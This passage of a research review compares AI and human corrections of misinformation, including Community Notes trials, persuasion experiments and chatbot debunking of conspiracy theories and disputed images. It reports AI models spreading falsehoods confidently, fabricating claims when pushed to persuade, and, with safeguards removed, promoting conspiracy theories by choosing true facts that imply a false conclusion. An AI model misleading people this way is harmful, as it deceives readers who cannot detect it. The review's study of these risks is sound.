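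*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a more recent field trial on X, which lets outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes. These notes carry a visible AI label and go through the same rating process as notes by volunteers. Li and Bakker built such a program and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The program skipped about 29% of the posts it considered because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and about 7% because it had too little evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

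Raters found the AI's notes more helpful than those written by people. On a 100-point scale, the AI's lead was about 10 points among centrists and nearly as large among left-leaning raters, but the researchers estimated it at only about 1 point among right-leaning raters. This seems to conflict with Hegemann's finding that Republicans respond best to AI labels, although the two experiments measured different things.

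Raters also preferred the AI's notes only slightly. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI's note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons. Raters more often credited the AI's notes with good sources and less often found them argumentative. But they also more often thought the AI's notes unnecessary, sometimes because the AI had corrected a joke.

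X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI's notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%). Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. The program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and X's scoring system holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly but significantly higher.

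The trial has two weaknesses as evidence about corrections in general. A rating of "helpful" comes from a volunteer who chose to judge notes, and it doesn't show that anyone who believed the post changed their mind. The human notes also weren't entirely free of AI, since 2.6% of them cited an answer from Grok.

The AI's notes had little or no advantage over human ones on posts about AI-generated content, the result most relevant to disputed pictures. Their lead was largest on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. Li and Bakker point out that their program had no reverse image search and no access to a SynthID check, and they suggest adding both.

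### Live conversations with paid persuaders

A conversation, unlike a written note, lets a persuader answer objections as they arise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether skilled and well-paid people could match AI at persuading others in conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or one of several AI models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The models had instructions to persuade by providing information. The table shows how well each group of people did compared with a chat about an unrelated subject.

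| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour plus about £8 per conversation | Four days' notice and about three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | £30 an hour plus about £8.50 per conversation | Three weeks' notice, eight paid hours of research and a say in choosing the topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |
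| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour plus about £10 per conversation | About eight more paid hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | One week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The payment for each conversation depended on how persuasive the person was relative to the AI, which gave people a direct reason to try to beat it. Every group except the ordinary workers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from their own experiment, while its leads over the other groups are based on all the AI conversations on policy.

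The debaters, who included four world champions, received coaching after losing to the AI. They could chat with it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. None of the 318 estimates of individual people's persuasiveness exceeded the AI's average.

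The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage in these experiments therefore came largely from how much it could write. The debaters were also at a disadvantage because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while their partner was writing.

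The AI's lead over the human persuaders shrank with time. By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

These conversations were about policy opinions, which have no correct answer. A quiz experiment comes closer to a dispute over facts. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. Each persuader had to promote an assigned answer, right or wrong, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose it. The rules barred participants from searching the web or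 using AI tools, so the people had to rely on what they already knew.

| Answer the persuader promoted | Quiz takers who chose it with Claude | Quiz takers who chose it with a person | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Incorrect | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about three times as large when promoting the wrong answer as when promoting the right one. Some of this difference arose because people promoting the right answer already succeeded 85% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Measured by odds instead of percentage points, Claude's lead was still larger for wrong answers, but not by much. An AI that is better than people at correcting mistakes can therefore also be better at causing them. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders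 did not.

Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI. A chatbot that identifies itself could do worse than the AI did in either of these experiments. Ballot and colleagues found that an AI label cut the effect of a conversation by about 45% compared with a human label. The same cut would reduce the AI's effect in the policy experiments from about 13 points to 7, below the debaters' effect and about equal to the canvassers'. This is a pessimistic case, since Boissin and colleagues found no loss from the label.

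### What carries over to disputed images

No published trial appears to compare AI and human correctors on whether an image is authentic. Among the nearest experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* shows that warning labels reduce belief in what AI-made images imply, but it compares labelled posts with unlabelled ones. *Is this real?* compares how well people and machines detect deepfakes, not how well they persuade others. Any answer for images therefore has to come from the experiments on text, and some of their findings should carry over better than others.

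The finding that an AI or human label matters little probably depends on readers being able to follow the argument. A person who believes a conspiracy theory can weigh a fact that contradicts it, whoever supplies the fact, but a verdict based on an image's pixels offers much less to weigh. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports that a warning does not enable viewers to see a video's flaws for themselves, so its success may depend on trust in whoever issued it. If a chatbot replies only that a picture is "AI-generated", readers have to decide whether to trust the chatbot, and its name and political reputation are likely to matter more than in most of the text experiments.

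A chatbot's correction depends less on trust when it includes evidence that readers can check. If the chatbot links to an earlier copy of a photograph with a different caption, readers can compare the two and reach the same conclusion without trusting the chatbot. They can also check a named photographer's original post or a satellite view of the street. An AI's correction with this kind of evidence should work about as well as a person's with the same evidence, although nobody has tested this with images.

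The AI's advantage in live conversation is less likely to carry over to public threads on X, because it came from long, rapid replies to people who had agreed to talk for a quarter of an hour. Most people who tag Grok ask only once, and many of those who read the answer never take part. A private chat about a picture is closer to the experiments, but a dispute over one photograph may lack the supply of facts and arguments that the policy debates offered. An AI that has only two relevant facts gains little from being able to write 300 words a second, and may pad them with weaker ones.

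Persuasion depended little on accuracy in these experiments, so accuracy matters more for images than the results might suggest. In the policy conversations, people were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. The quiz takers often accepted Claude's wrong answers. A chatbot that wrongly dismisses a genuine photograph can therefore be as convincing as one that correctly exposes a fake. Grok's fluency helped the wrong side of the dispute when it insisted that Mariam Dawwas was a child in Yemen.

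Fact-checkers cover few disputed pictures, so for most of them the alternative to a correction from an AI is no correction. Even if a chatbot is somewhat less persuasive than an expert, its accurate answer could help more people if it arrives within a minute and no expert ever responds. When someone with first-hand knowledge is available, such as the photographer, a chatbot has good reason to quote that person by name, because the reader then gets both the evidence and a human source.

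## Which features of a dialogue change beliefs

The experiments by Boissin, Ballot and their colleagues follow a method that Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants explain why they believe a conspiracy theory, and a language model uses their answers to summarize the belief in one sentence. They rate this summary before and after a three-round conversation in which a chatbot answers their reasons. A comparison group talks with the chatbot about something unrelated.

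In the two experiments of 2024, the conversations reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's ratings vary), and the reduction was still present two months later. Earlier corrections of conspiracy theories usually had modest effects, especially on committed believers. But the method did not show why the conversations worked. Besides supplying facts, the chatbot was polite, wordy and apparently neutral, and it could answer objections. Writing out their reasons might also have weakened participants' belief.

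### Removing one feature at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these causes. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked to GPT-4. Some had the standard dialogue, and the others had one of seven versions that each changed a single feature. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each average is.

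| Version of the dialogue | People | Mean fall in belief (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 333 | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 131 | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
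| Rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Belief rated before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the ban on facts and reasoning made a detectable difference. It also reduced the share of people who crossed from the "true" side of the scale to the "false" side, from 16.5% to 5.7%.

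For each of the other six versions, Costello and colleagues put the probability that it kept at least half of the standard dialogue's effect at 97% or more. Tone, length and openness about the AI's aim could still have some effect. With groups of this size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. It could easily have missed a loss of 3 points from telling people that the AI wanted to change their minds.

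In the version without facts, GPT-4 still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the person to think about others, such as the victims of 9/11 and the first responders. It cited a credible source in 2% of first messages, compared with 80% in the standard version. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The fall of 3.8 points may overstate the effect of this approach, because the first experiment had no comparison group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic.

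To remove "facts", the researchers told the model to avoid counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and reasoned argument all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. A later analysis of 1,963 conversations from both experiments found almost no relation between belief change and the number of specific factual claims the AI made. Belief fell more when a larger share of the AI's claims were about what would follow if the theory were true, for example that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for 50 years. A 10-point increase in the share of such claims was associated with an extra fall of 1.5 points, while the same increase in moral and political claims was associated with a fall 2 points smaller. These are correlations, and the AI may have argued differently with people who were harder to persuade.

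The short replies halved the length of the AI's side of the conversation and cut its factual claims by about a third, with no detectable loss of effect on beliefs. The model mainly dropped sociable remarks and kept the rebuttal. When people whose belief had fallen explained why, most cited facts, evidence or logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

### One message or a conversation

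The second experiment tested whether people need to talk back and forth with the AI. The researchers used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and assigned 903 participants to the standard dialogue, a single message or an unrelated chat. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. After adjusting for the unrelated chat and for people's starting beliefs, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 101%, so the dialogue may add a good deal or nothing.

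More people dropped out of the dialogue (5.1%) than out of the single message (0.8%). If none of the dropouts changed their minds, the dialogue's effect relative to the unrelated chat was 12.5 points and the single message's was 10.3 points, or 82% as large.

Conversation had a clearer advantage in a much larger study of political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and that the advantage for GPT-4.5 was 52%. The messages therefore had 71% and 66% of the conversations' effect, respectively, which is within the range consistent with the conspiracy experiment.

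The single-message result in the conspiracy experiment is encouraging for chatbots on X, where most people ask once and leave. But that message differed from a typical reply to "is this true?" because participants had already written down what they believed and why, and the AI responded to those reasons. People who tag Grok under a photograph often don't explain what they believe or why.

### Strong beliefs, friends and party

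Disputes over wartime pictures involve people who care about the answer and whose friends agree with them. The dialogue still worked on people like this, though perhaps less well. In the second experiment, it lowered belief, relative to the unrelated chat, by 9.8 points among people who called the theory very or extremely important to their view of the world and by 14.7 points among everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference of this size would be easy to miss.

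Participants also reported how many people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points, compared with about 13 overall. Again, the researchers could not establish that this agreement made a difference. Having heard many counterarguments before did not predict a smaller effect, but people who had found those arguments weak were harder to persuade.

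The evidence on whether the effect differs by party is mixed. The dialogue's effect was 4.5 points smaller for Republicans than for Democrats, with a range from 10.2 points smaller to 1.2 points larger. The single message worked equally well on both. In the first experiment, Republicans' beliefs also fell by about 5 points less, but this difference is hard to interpret because the experiment had no comparison group. The two parties may also have named different theories, some easier to rebut than others.

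Chatbots reduced belief more among people who trusted AI more, but they also worked on people with fairly low trust. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. The effect was 2.1 points larger for each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale. People one standard deviation below average in trust still reduced their belief by 10.7 points more than the comparison group did.

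Participants in these experiments each talked to the AI privately in a paid survey, so they could lower their belief ratings without losing face. The version presented as a debate was the closest to an argument and worked as well as the standard one, but the only opponent was a polite AI. Someone who has just accused a politician of spreading fake photographs has a public position to defend, and the experiments cannot show how much harder that makes it to back down.

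### Events that are still unfolding

Most of the theories in these experiments were old, and the AI could draw on decades of published rebuttals. A new photograph is more like a news event about which little is known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories about two such events in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran the first experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covers 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all of whom suspected a conspiracy.

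Some participants discussed their suspicion with a version of Google's Gemini for at least five exchanges. Others read a fact sheet with 15 sourced points about the event, and the rest debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions. Both shootings happened after the models' training, so the researchers wrote the known facts into Gemini's instructions. For the Trump shooting, these covered what investigators had confirmed, which rumours others had already debunked and what was still unresolved, such as the gunman's motive. The instructions also listed images as verified, so the model did not have to judge any pictures.

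| Fall in belief from the conversation, compared with | Trump shooting (points) | Kirk killing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The chat about cats and dogs | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| The fact sheet | 5.6 | 6.5 |

By subtraction, the fact sheet lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the chat about pets. Facts therefore did little when they did not address a person's reason for suspicion. Unlike the sheet, the conversation was both tailored and interactive. The single-message experiment suggests that tailoring accounts for most of the difference, although that experiment concerned other theories and used another model.

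Gemini argued differently when little was known about an event. In conversations after the Trump shooting, the share of its sentences that used evidence and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about old conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much was unknown, recommended reliable sources and asked questions such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?" More facts were available after Kirk's death, and Gemini then argued much as it did about old theories, but with more emphasis on the harm conspiracy theories do.

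A difference in instructions may explain why this result seems to conflict with the failure of the version without facts. The earlier ban covered critical thinking as well as evidence. In the Trump conversations, Gemini could still point out that nobody had produced evidence of a plot and that an unanswered question is not proof of one. The researchers did not vary these tactics at random, so they can't say which worked. They suggest that new beliefs may be easier to change because people have had less time to settle into them.

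The conversations weakened people's suspicions more easily than they built confidence in another account. They did not measurably raise trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because there hardly was an official explanation. For the Kirk killing, they raised trust in the official explanation by 5 points out of 100 compared with the chat about pets. The effect did not differ reliably between parties in either experiment.

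In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, although its instructions described the killing. That is roughly 3% of the debunking conversations, if half of the 1,982 people in the full sample had one, as the researchers planned. A chatbot could make the same error when someone asks about a picture of a recent event, because a model may treat an event missing from its training data as one that did not happen.

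The conversations had little lasting influence on how people judged other events, so someone whom a chatbot has talked out of one false claim may be just as ready to believe the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman near him. The odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden were about half as high among people who had talked to Gemini about the first. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church less than three weeks later. They seemed to lower belief in conspiracy theories generally by 3.3 points, but the drop shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

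### The cost of pressing a model to persuade

In their 2025 experiments with 76,977 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues gave AI models eight strategies for persuading people on 707 political issues. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing them to be as persuasive as possible.

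The same instruction made some models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when given this instruction, 62% of them accurate, and fewer than ten with the other strategies, 78% of them accurate. That works out to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Using a second model to choose the replies it predicted would be most persuasive also lowered accuracy, but only by about 2 percentage points.

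The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, its accuracy fell a little further but it became no more persuasive. They therefore think the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a developer can remove them without making the chatbot less convincing. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may make fewer errors under the same conditions.

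Adding more facts may not always make a chatbot more persuasive. The conspiracy experiments found no relation between the number of factual claims and belief change. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared seven leading models on two political issues, found that explicit sources and numbers were not strongly associated with larger changes of opinion, while calls to action were. Both findings are correlational, but together with the evidence that short replies were no less persuasive, they suggest that a few relevant facts can change beliefs as much as a long list.

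An AI can also persuade people of something false, as the quiz experiment with Claude showed. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Another AI model with web access rated the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100.

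| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Accuracy of claims for | Accuracy of claims against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 | 91 |

The AI was no better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them until the researchers told it to be truthful. That instruction cut its ability to promote them by more than half and left its ability to debunk them about the same. When asked to promote a theory, in some conversations it began by defending the theory, turned to accurate information and ended up arguing against it. It still raised belief by nearly 5 points on average, apparently by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, which checking each claim separately would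 not catch.

Participants could not be relied on to notice that an AI was misleading them. They rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more cooperative than the one that debunked them, and they rated its arguments as stronger. A company that judged its chatbot by such ratings would have preferred the one that misled people. However, when a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

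Telling the AI to inform people carries less risk than telling it to persuade them. In the standard dialogue, the AI had to argue against whatever theory the participant named. In the informing version, it described the main evidence and explained which claims were true and which false, and belief fell by just as much. Persuasion is riskier because some participants believed things that might be true. An AI model that checked the theories in the first experiment rated about 70% of them false or mostly false, but 7.5% plausible or mostly true. In the standard dialogue, belief fell by 13.4 points among people with false theories and 11.0 points overall, which implies a fall of roughly 5 points among the rest, whose theories might have some truth in them.

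### From conspiracy theories to a disputed picture

The dispute over one theory in these experiments, that NASA staged the moon landings, is largely about pictures. Believers often point to the photographs and film, and the AI replied with details such as the rod that held out the top edge of the flag. Of the theories common enough to compare, belief in this one fell the most, by about 21 points among people who received a version of the dialogue with facts. The second experiment, which had a comparison group, found no significant difference between theories, so the ranking is only suggestive. The drop still shows people accepting a factual explanation of something that looks wrong in a picture.

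People have had more than 50 years to write such explanations about the moon landing, but a photograph posted this morning may have none. A reply that called the picture fake and urged the reader to think of the victims would resemble the version without facts, which hardly worked. But often the facts exist and the chatbot has not found them, as with the photograph of Mariam Dawwas. With those facts, Grok could have answered a sceptic much as the AI answered people who doubted the moon landing.

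When few facts are available, the Trump experiment is a less reliable guide to disputes over photographs than it first appears. Gemini could argue that nobody had found evidence of a plot, which is a good reason to doubt a claim about a secret plot. In a dispute over a photograph, missing evidence does not favour one side in the same way. A chatbot that points to it can make either side less certain but cannot show which is right, and if the photograph is genuine, it may weaken a correct belief.

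In every debunking experiment described here, the researchers also decided in advance that the theory should be debunked, but a chatbot asked about a picture has to judge for itself whether the picture is genuine. Telling Grok to use only accurate arguments might not have prevented its error about Mariam Dawwas, because the details it gave were true of another photograph.

The experiments also suggest asking people why they doubt the picture, which chatbots usually don't do in a dispute. One person may have noticed a strange hand, another may distrust the account that posted it, and a third may have seen the same scene with a different caption. Each needs a different fact in reply. A general list of facts about the shootings changed few minds, while a single message that answered people's own reasons had most of the effect of a full conversation.

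## Dialogues about disputed images and what remains afterwards

The conspiracy experiments measured whether people gave up a belief they already held. Someone who argues about one picture will soon meet another, so it also matters whether talking to a chatbot helps people judge the next picture on their own. Three trials have measured how accurately people judge pictures with a chatbot's help and afterwards without it. In each, people were more accurate with the help, but none found a reliable improvement once the chatbot was gone.

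### Eighty people and eight pairs

In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested 80 people on news headlines paired with images. Some pairs were true but looked implausible, such as Donald Trump at a McDonald's, and others were fabrications made to look credible. Each person judged four pairs, discussed each with GPT-4o for three rounds and judged it again. They then judged four new pairs alone. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% on the pairs they had discussed, but was about 60% on the new ones.

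The rise shows that people accept a correct answer when a chatbot argues for it, but not that a chatbot can find that answer, because the prompt told GPT-4o to argue from "ground truth". In preliminary tests with the final prompt, the model was right every time when it could see the image and search the web for the headline. It was right 79% of the time without the image and 43% of the time without search. Most of its accuracy therefore came from web search, which works best when news outlets have already covered the story.

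The study used only eight pairs, so one or two unusual ones could have shifted the averages. It also didn't compare the dialogues with a human or a written correction, so something other than the dialogue itself may have caused the gain. A much simpler correction can have a large effect. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) told 212 Americans, without giving reasons, which of 40 illustrated headlines were true and which were false. Average belief in the false ones fell from 4.1 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, although the instructions asked people to take these labels into account.

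### A month with the chatbot

Rani's team then repeated the exercise over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In each session, they judged four pairs alone, discussed them with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds, judged them again, and then judged new pairs without help.

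Accuracy was on average 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot than before the conversation. But accuracy on the new pairs at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Nearly all of this decline was in judgments of fabricated news. Based on the fitted trend, accuracy fell over the month by about 26 points for fabricated items and 3 points for real ones, though the drop for real items could easily be due to chance.

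In the first version of their paper, Rani and colleagues concluded that AI "ultimately degrades" people's ability to detect misinformation. In the second version, published in 2026, they say only that it may. They also added an analysis of the judgments people made at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot. If a month of AI help had eroded people's skill, those judgments should have become worse too. They worsened by 6.8 points, but the decline was not statistically significant.

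The larger decline therefore appeared only right after people had used the chatbot. They may have stopped looking closely once they were used to hearing the answer, or lost interest by the third 40-minute session. The later pairs may also have been harder. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group who did the same tasks without AI, a limitation stated in the second version.

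The month-long study also made the chatbot look more reliable than it was. Before the study began, the researchers found that the chatbot misclassified six of the 55 pairs they had selected, and they removed those six. A public chatbot would give users those wrong answers, and people who had learned to trust it might well accept them.

Participants' accounts are a poor guide to what they learned. Rani and colleagues classed 27% as initially sceptical of the AI but increasingly confident in it. One of them said at first that the AI had taught them nothing, but by week four credited it with teaching them to compare sources. Yet the group as a whole was getting worse at judging new pairs alone.

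When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better alone afterwards. The evidence is thin, because it rests on about 48 cases and the correlation was barely statistically significant in an analysis of many strategies. Still, it was a reason to test whether a chatbot teaches better by asking questions before giving answers.

### False captions in three countries

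Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, preregistered their analysis plan and tested such a chatbot on miscaptioned images in the United States, India and Singapore. One item presented a photograph of a 2020 parade in Ohio where Amish people rallied for Trump as evidence that more than 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024.

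The researchers assigned about 4,300 people to four groups. The paper's figure of about 2,200 participants covers only the chatbot and control groups. The control group saw unrelated news, while the other three received links to sources, a written explanation or a conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot followed a five-step script. It asked what the picture showed and whether it fitted the caption, presented the original caption, asked about the source and other evidence, and gave a verdict only at the end.

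The first two columns of results below show average discernment, where higher is better, and average willingness to share false claims, where lower is better, both on five-point scales. The last column shows how much each group's discernment changed over the following week compared with the control group's.

| Group | Discernment right afterwards | Willingness to share false claims | Change in discernment after a week, relative to control |
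|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.21 | 2.70 | – |
| Links | 3.22 | 2.54 | +0.02 |
| Written explanation | 3.23 | 2.56 | −0.01 |
| Chatbot | 3.27 | 2.54 | −0.10 |

Only the chatbot raised discernment significantly, and its effect was small. Jaidka and colleagues report a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.097, so the chatbot group scored on average about a tenth of a standard deviation above the control group. A person picked at random from the chatbot group would outscore a person picked at random from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

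The chatbot did better than no correction, but the trial does not show that it did better than the written explanation. The difference between those two groups was about 0.03 points, which chance could easily produce with groups of this size. All three corrections, including a few links, reduced willingness to share false claims by about the same amount. This effect appeared in India and Singapore but not in the United States, where the researchers ran the study just before the 2024 presidential election. It is also based on what people said they would share, not on what they actually shared.

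A week later, 2,142 people judged more claims without help. None of the corrections had a lasting advantage. The chatbot group's discernment fell by 0.10 points relative to the control group's, a marginal result (95% CI −0.22 to +0.02, *p* = 0.09). The chatbot group had started only 0.06 points ahead, so the data are consistent with its small lead disappearing.

Jaidka and colleagues argue that the decline is real and specific to the chatbot. In India it was clearly significant on one of two measures, and it was about as large on claims the chatbot had never discussed. In Singapore it was significant among people who saw a claim for the second time, a comparison of only 51 people with 62. But these are two results among many tests, and the American data showed no consistent decline. The trial provides no good evidence of lasting benefit from the chatbot and only weak evidence of lasting harm.

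Repetition might explain the result in Singapore. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* describes an earlier experiment in which repeating false headlines made them seem truer later, even when they were labeled false. A chatbot that restates a false caption at several steps could have this effect. However, Americans in all three correction groups did better, relative to the control group, on claims they had seen before, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

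### Why the conspiracy experiments found larger effects

The immediate effects in the 2024 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues were roughly eight to twelve times as large as Jaidka's, measured in standard deviations. Part of the gap is due to differences in what the studies measured. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments already held a conspiracy belief, but Jaidka's participants judged captions chosen by the researchers, which many may never have believed. Their discernment scores also depended on recognising true claims, and correcting a false claim does not necessarily help people do that.

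Participants in Jaidka's trial had plenty of room to improve, since the control group averaged 3.2 out of 5, but many seem to have made little use of the chatbot. People in Singapore typically spent less than a minute on the fact-checking step. Logged conversations across the three countries averaged 3.4 messages, which suggests that many people never completed the five steps. The researchers counted someone as having used the chatbot after a single exchange.

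The scripted format probably weakened the correction as well. In the later experiment by Costello and colleagues, the AI lost most of its effect only when it had to argue without facts. Jaidka's chatbot had the decisive fact, the original caption, but it asked people to interpret the picture before revealing it. One American answered the chatbot's questions about the Amish parade with vague remarks, then said the number of Amish people in Ohio made the march "more truthful". The chatbot pointed out the claim concerned another state and year, then continued its script. Another participant complained it kept repeating itself.

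Rani's chatbot produced large immediate gains with pictures by arguing directly for the right answer, so pictures are not the main reason for the gap. But no study has compared a direct chatbot with a questioning one on the same images, so how much the script matters is still a guess.

The difference in how long the effects lasted is easier to explain. Two months after the conspiracy conversations, the researchers asked people about the same theory they had discussed. The image trials mostly asked people to judge new pictures, which requires a skill and not just a memory of one correction. The experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings showed that the conspiracy conversations did not reliably teach such a skill either.

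Correcting a false claim about a picture can also leave the broader belief unchanged. One Indian participant in Jaidka's trial accepted that a photograph did not show what its caption said, but insisted that the plight of poor workers was the same. This was not necessarily an error, because a false caption doesn't show that the broader claim is false.

### Teaching people to check for themselves

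Teaching people directly has worked better than relying on them to learn from a chatbot's corrections, at least in the short term. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson among 1,200 Americans. The most effective lesson listed common flaws in AI-generated images, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, with an example image of each. The same tips without pictures helped less. A game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference.

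| Lesson | Fakes recognised right afterwards | Real images recognised right afterwards | Fakes recognised two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Illustrated tips | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons preserved trust in real images, but their statistical tests were inconclusive. The illustrated tips might have made people slightly better at recognising real pictures or as much as 9 points worse. After two weeks, people who had received tips still recognised about 5 points more of the fakes than the group without a lesson. The advantage was not significant for either set of tips, but some benefit may have remained that could not be confirmed with the smaller follow-up sample.

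A longer lesson also helped trained professionals. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute presentation by an expert and judged 40 more. The whole experiment took 90 minutes, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasted.

Practice alone seems to do little to help people recognize AI-generated images. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) did barely better than chance at telling AI-generated portraits from real ones, and improved little over repeated sessions. The researchers suggest that most viewers can see few or no useful clues. Lessons about visible flaws will therefore become less useful as generators improve, and they don't help with miscaptioned images.

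For those images, people need to learn to look for earlier copies and compare captions. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should show the source, the original caption and the result of a reverse image search, so that users can repeat the check. It could demonstrate the whole method once, then leave more of the steps to the user with each new picture. They did not test this, and they cite an hour-long, in-person course in India that did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. For now, a chatbot is much more likely to correct someone's mistake about one picture than to teach them to avoid similar mistakes.

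### How pictures raise belief and resist correction

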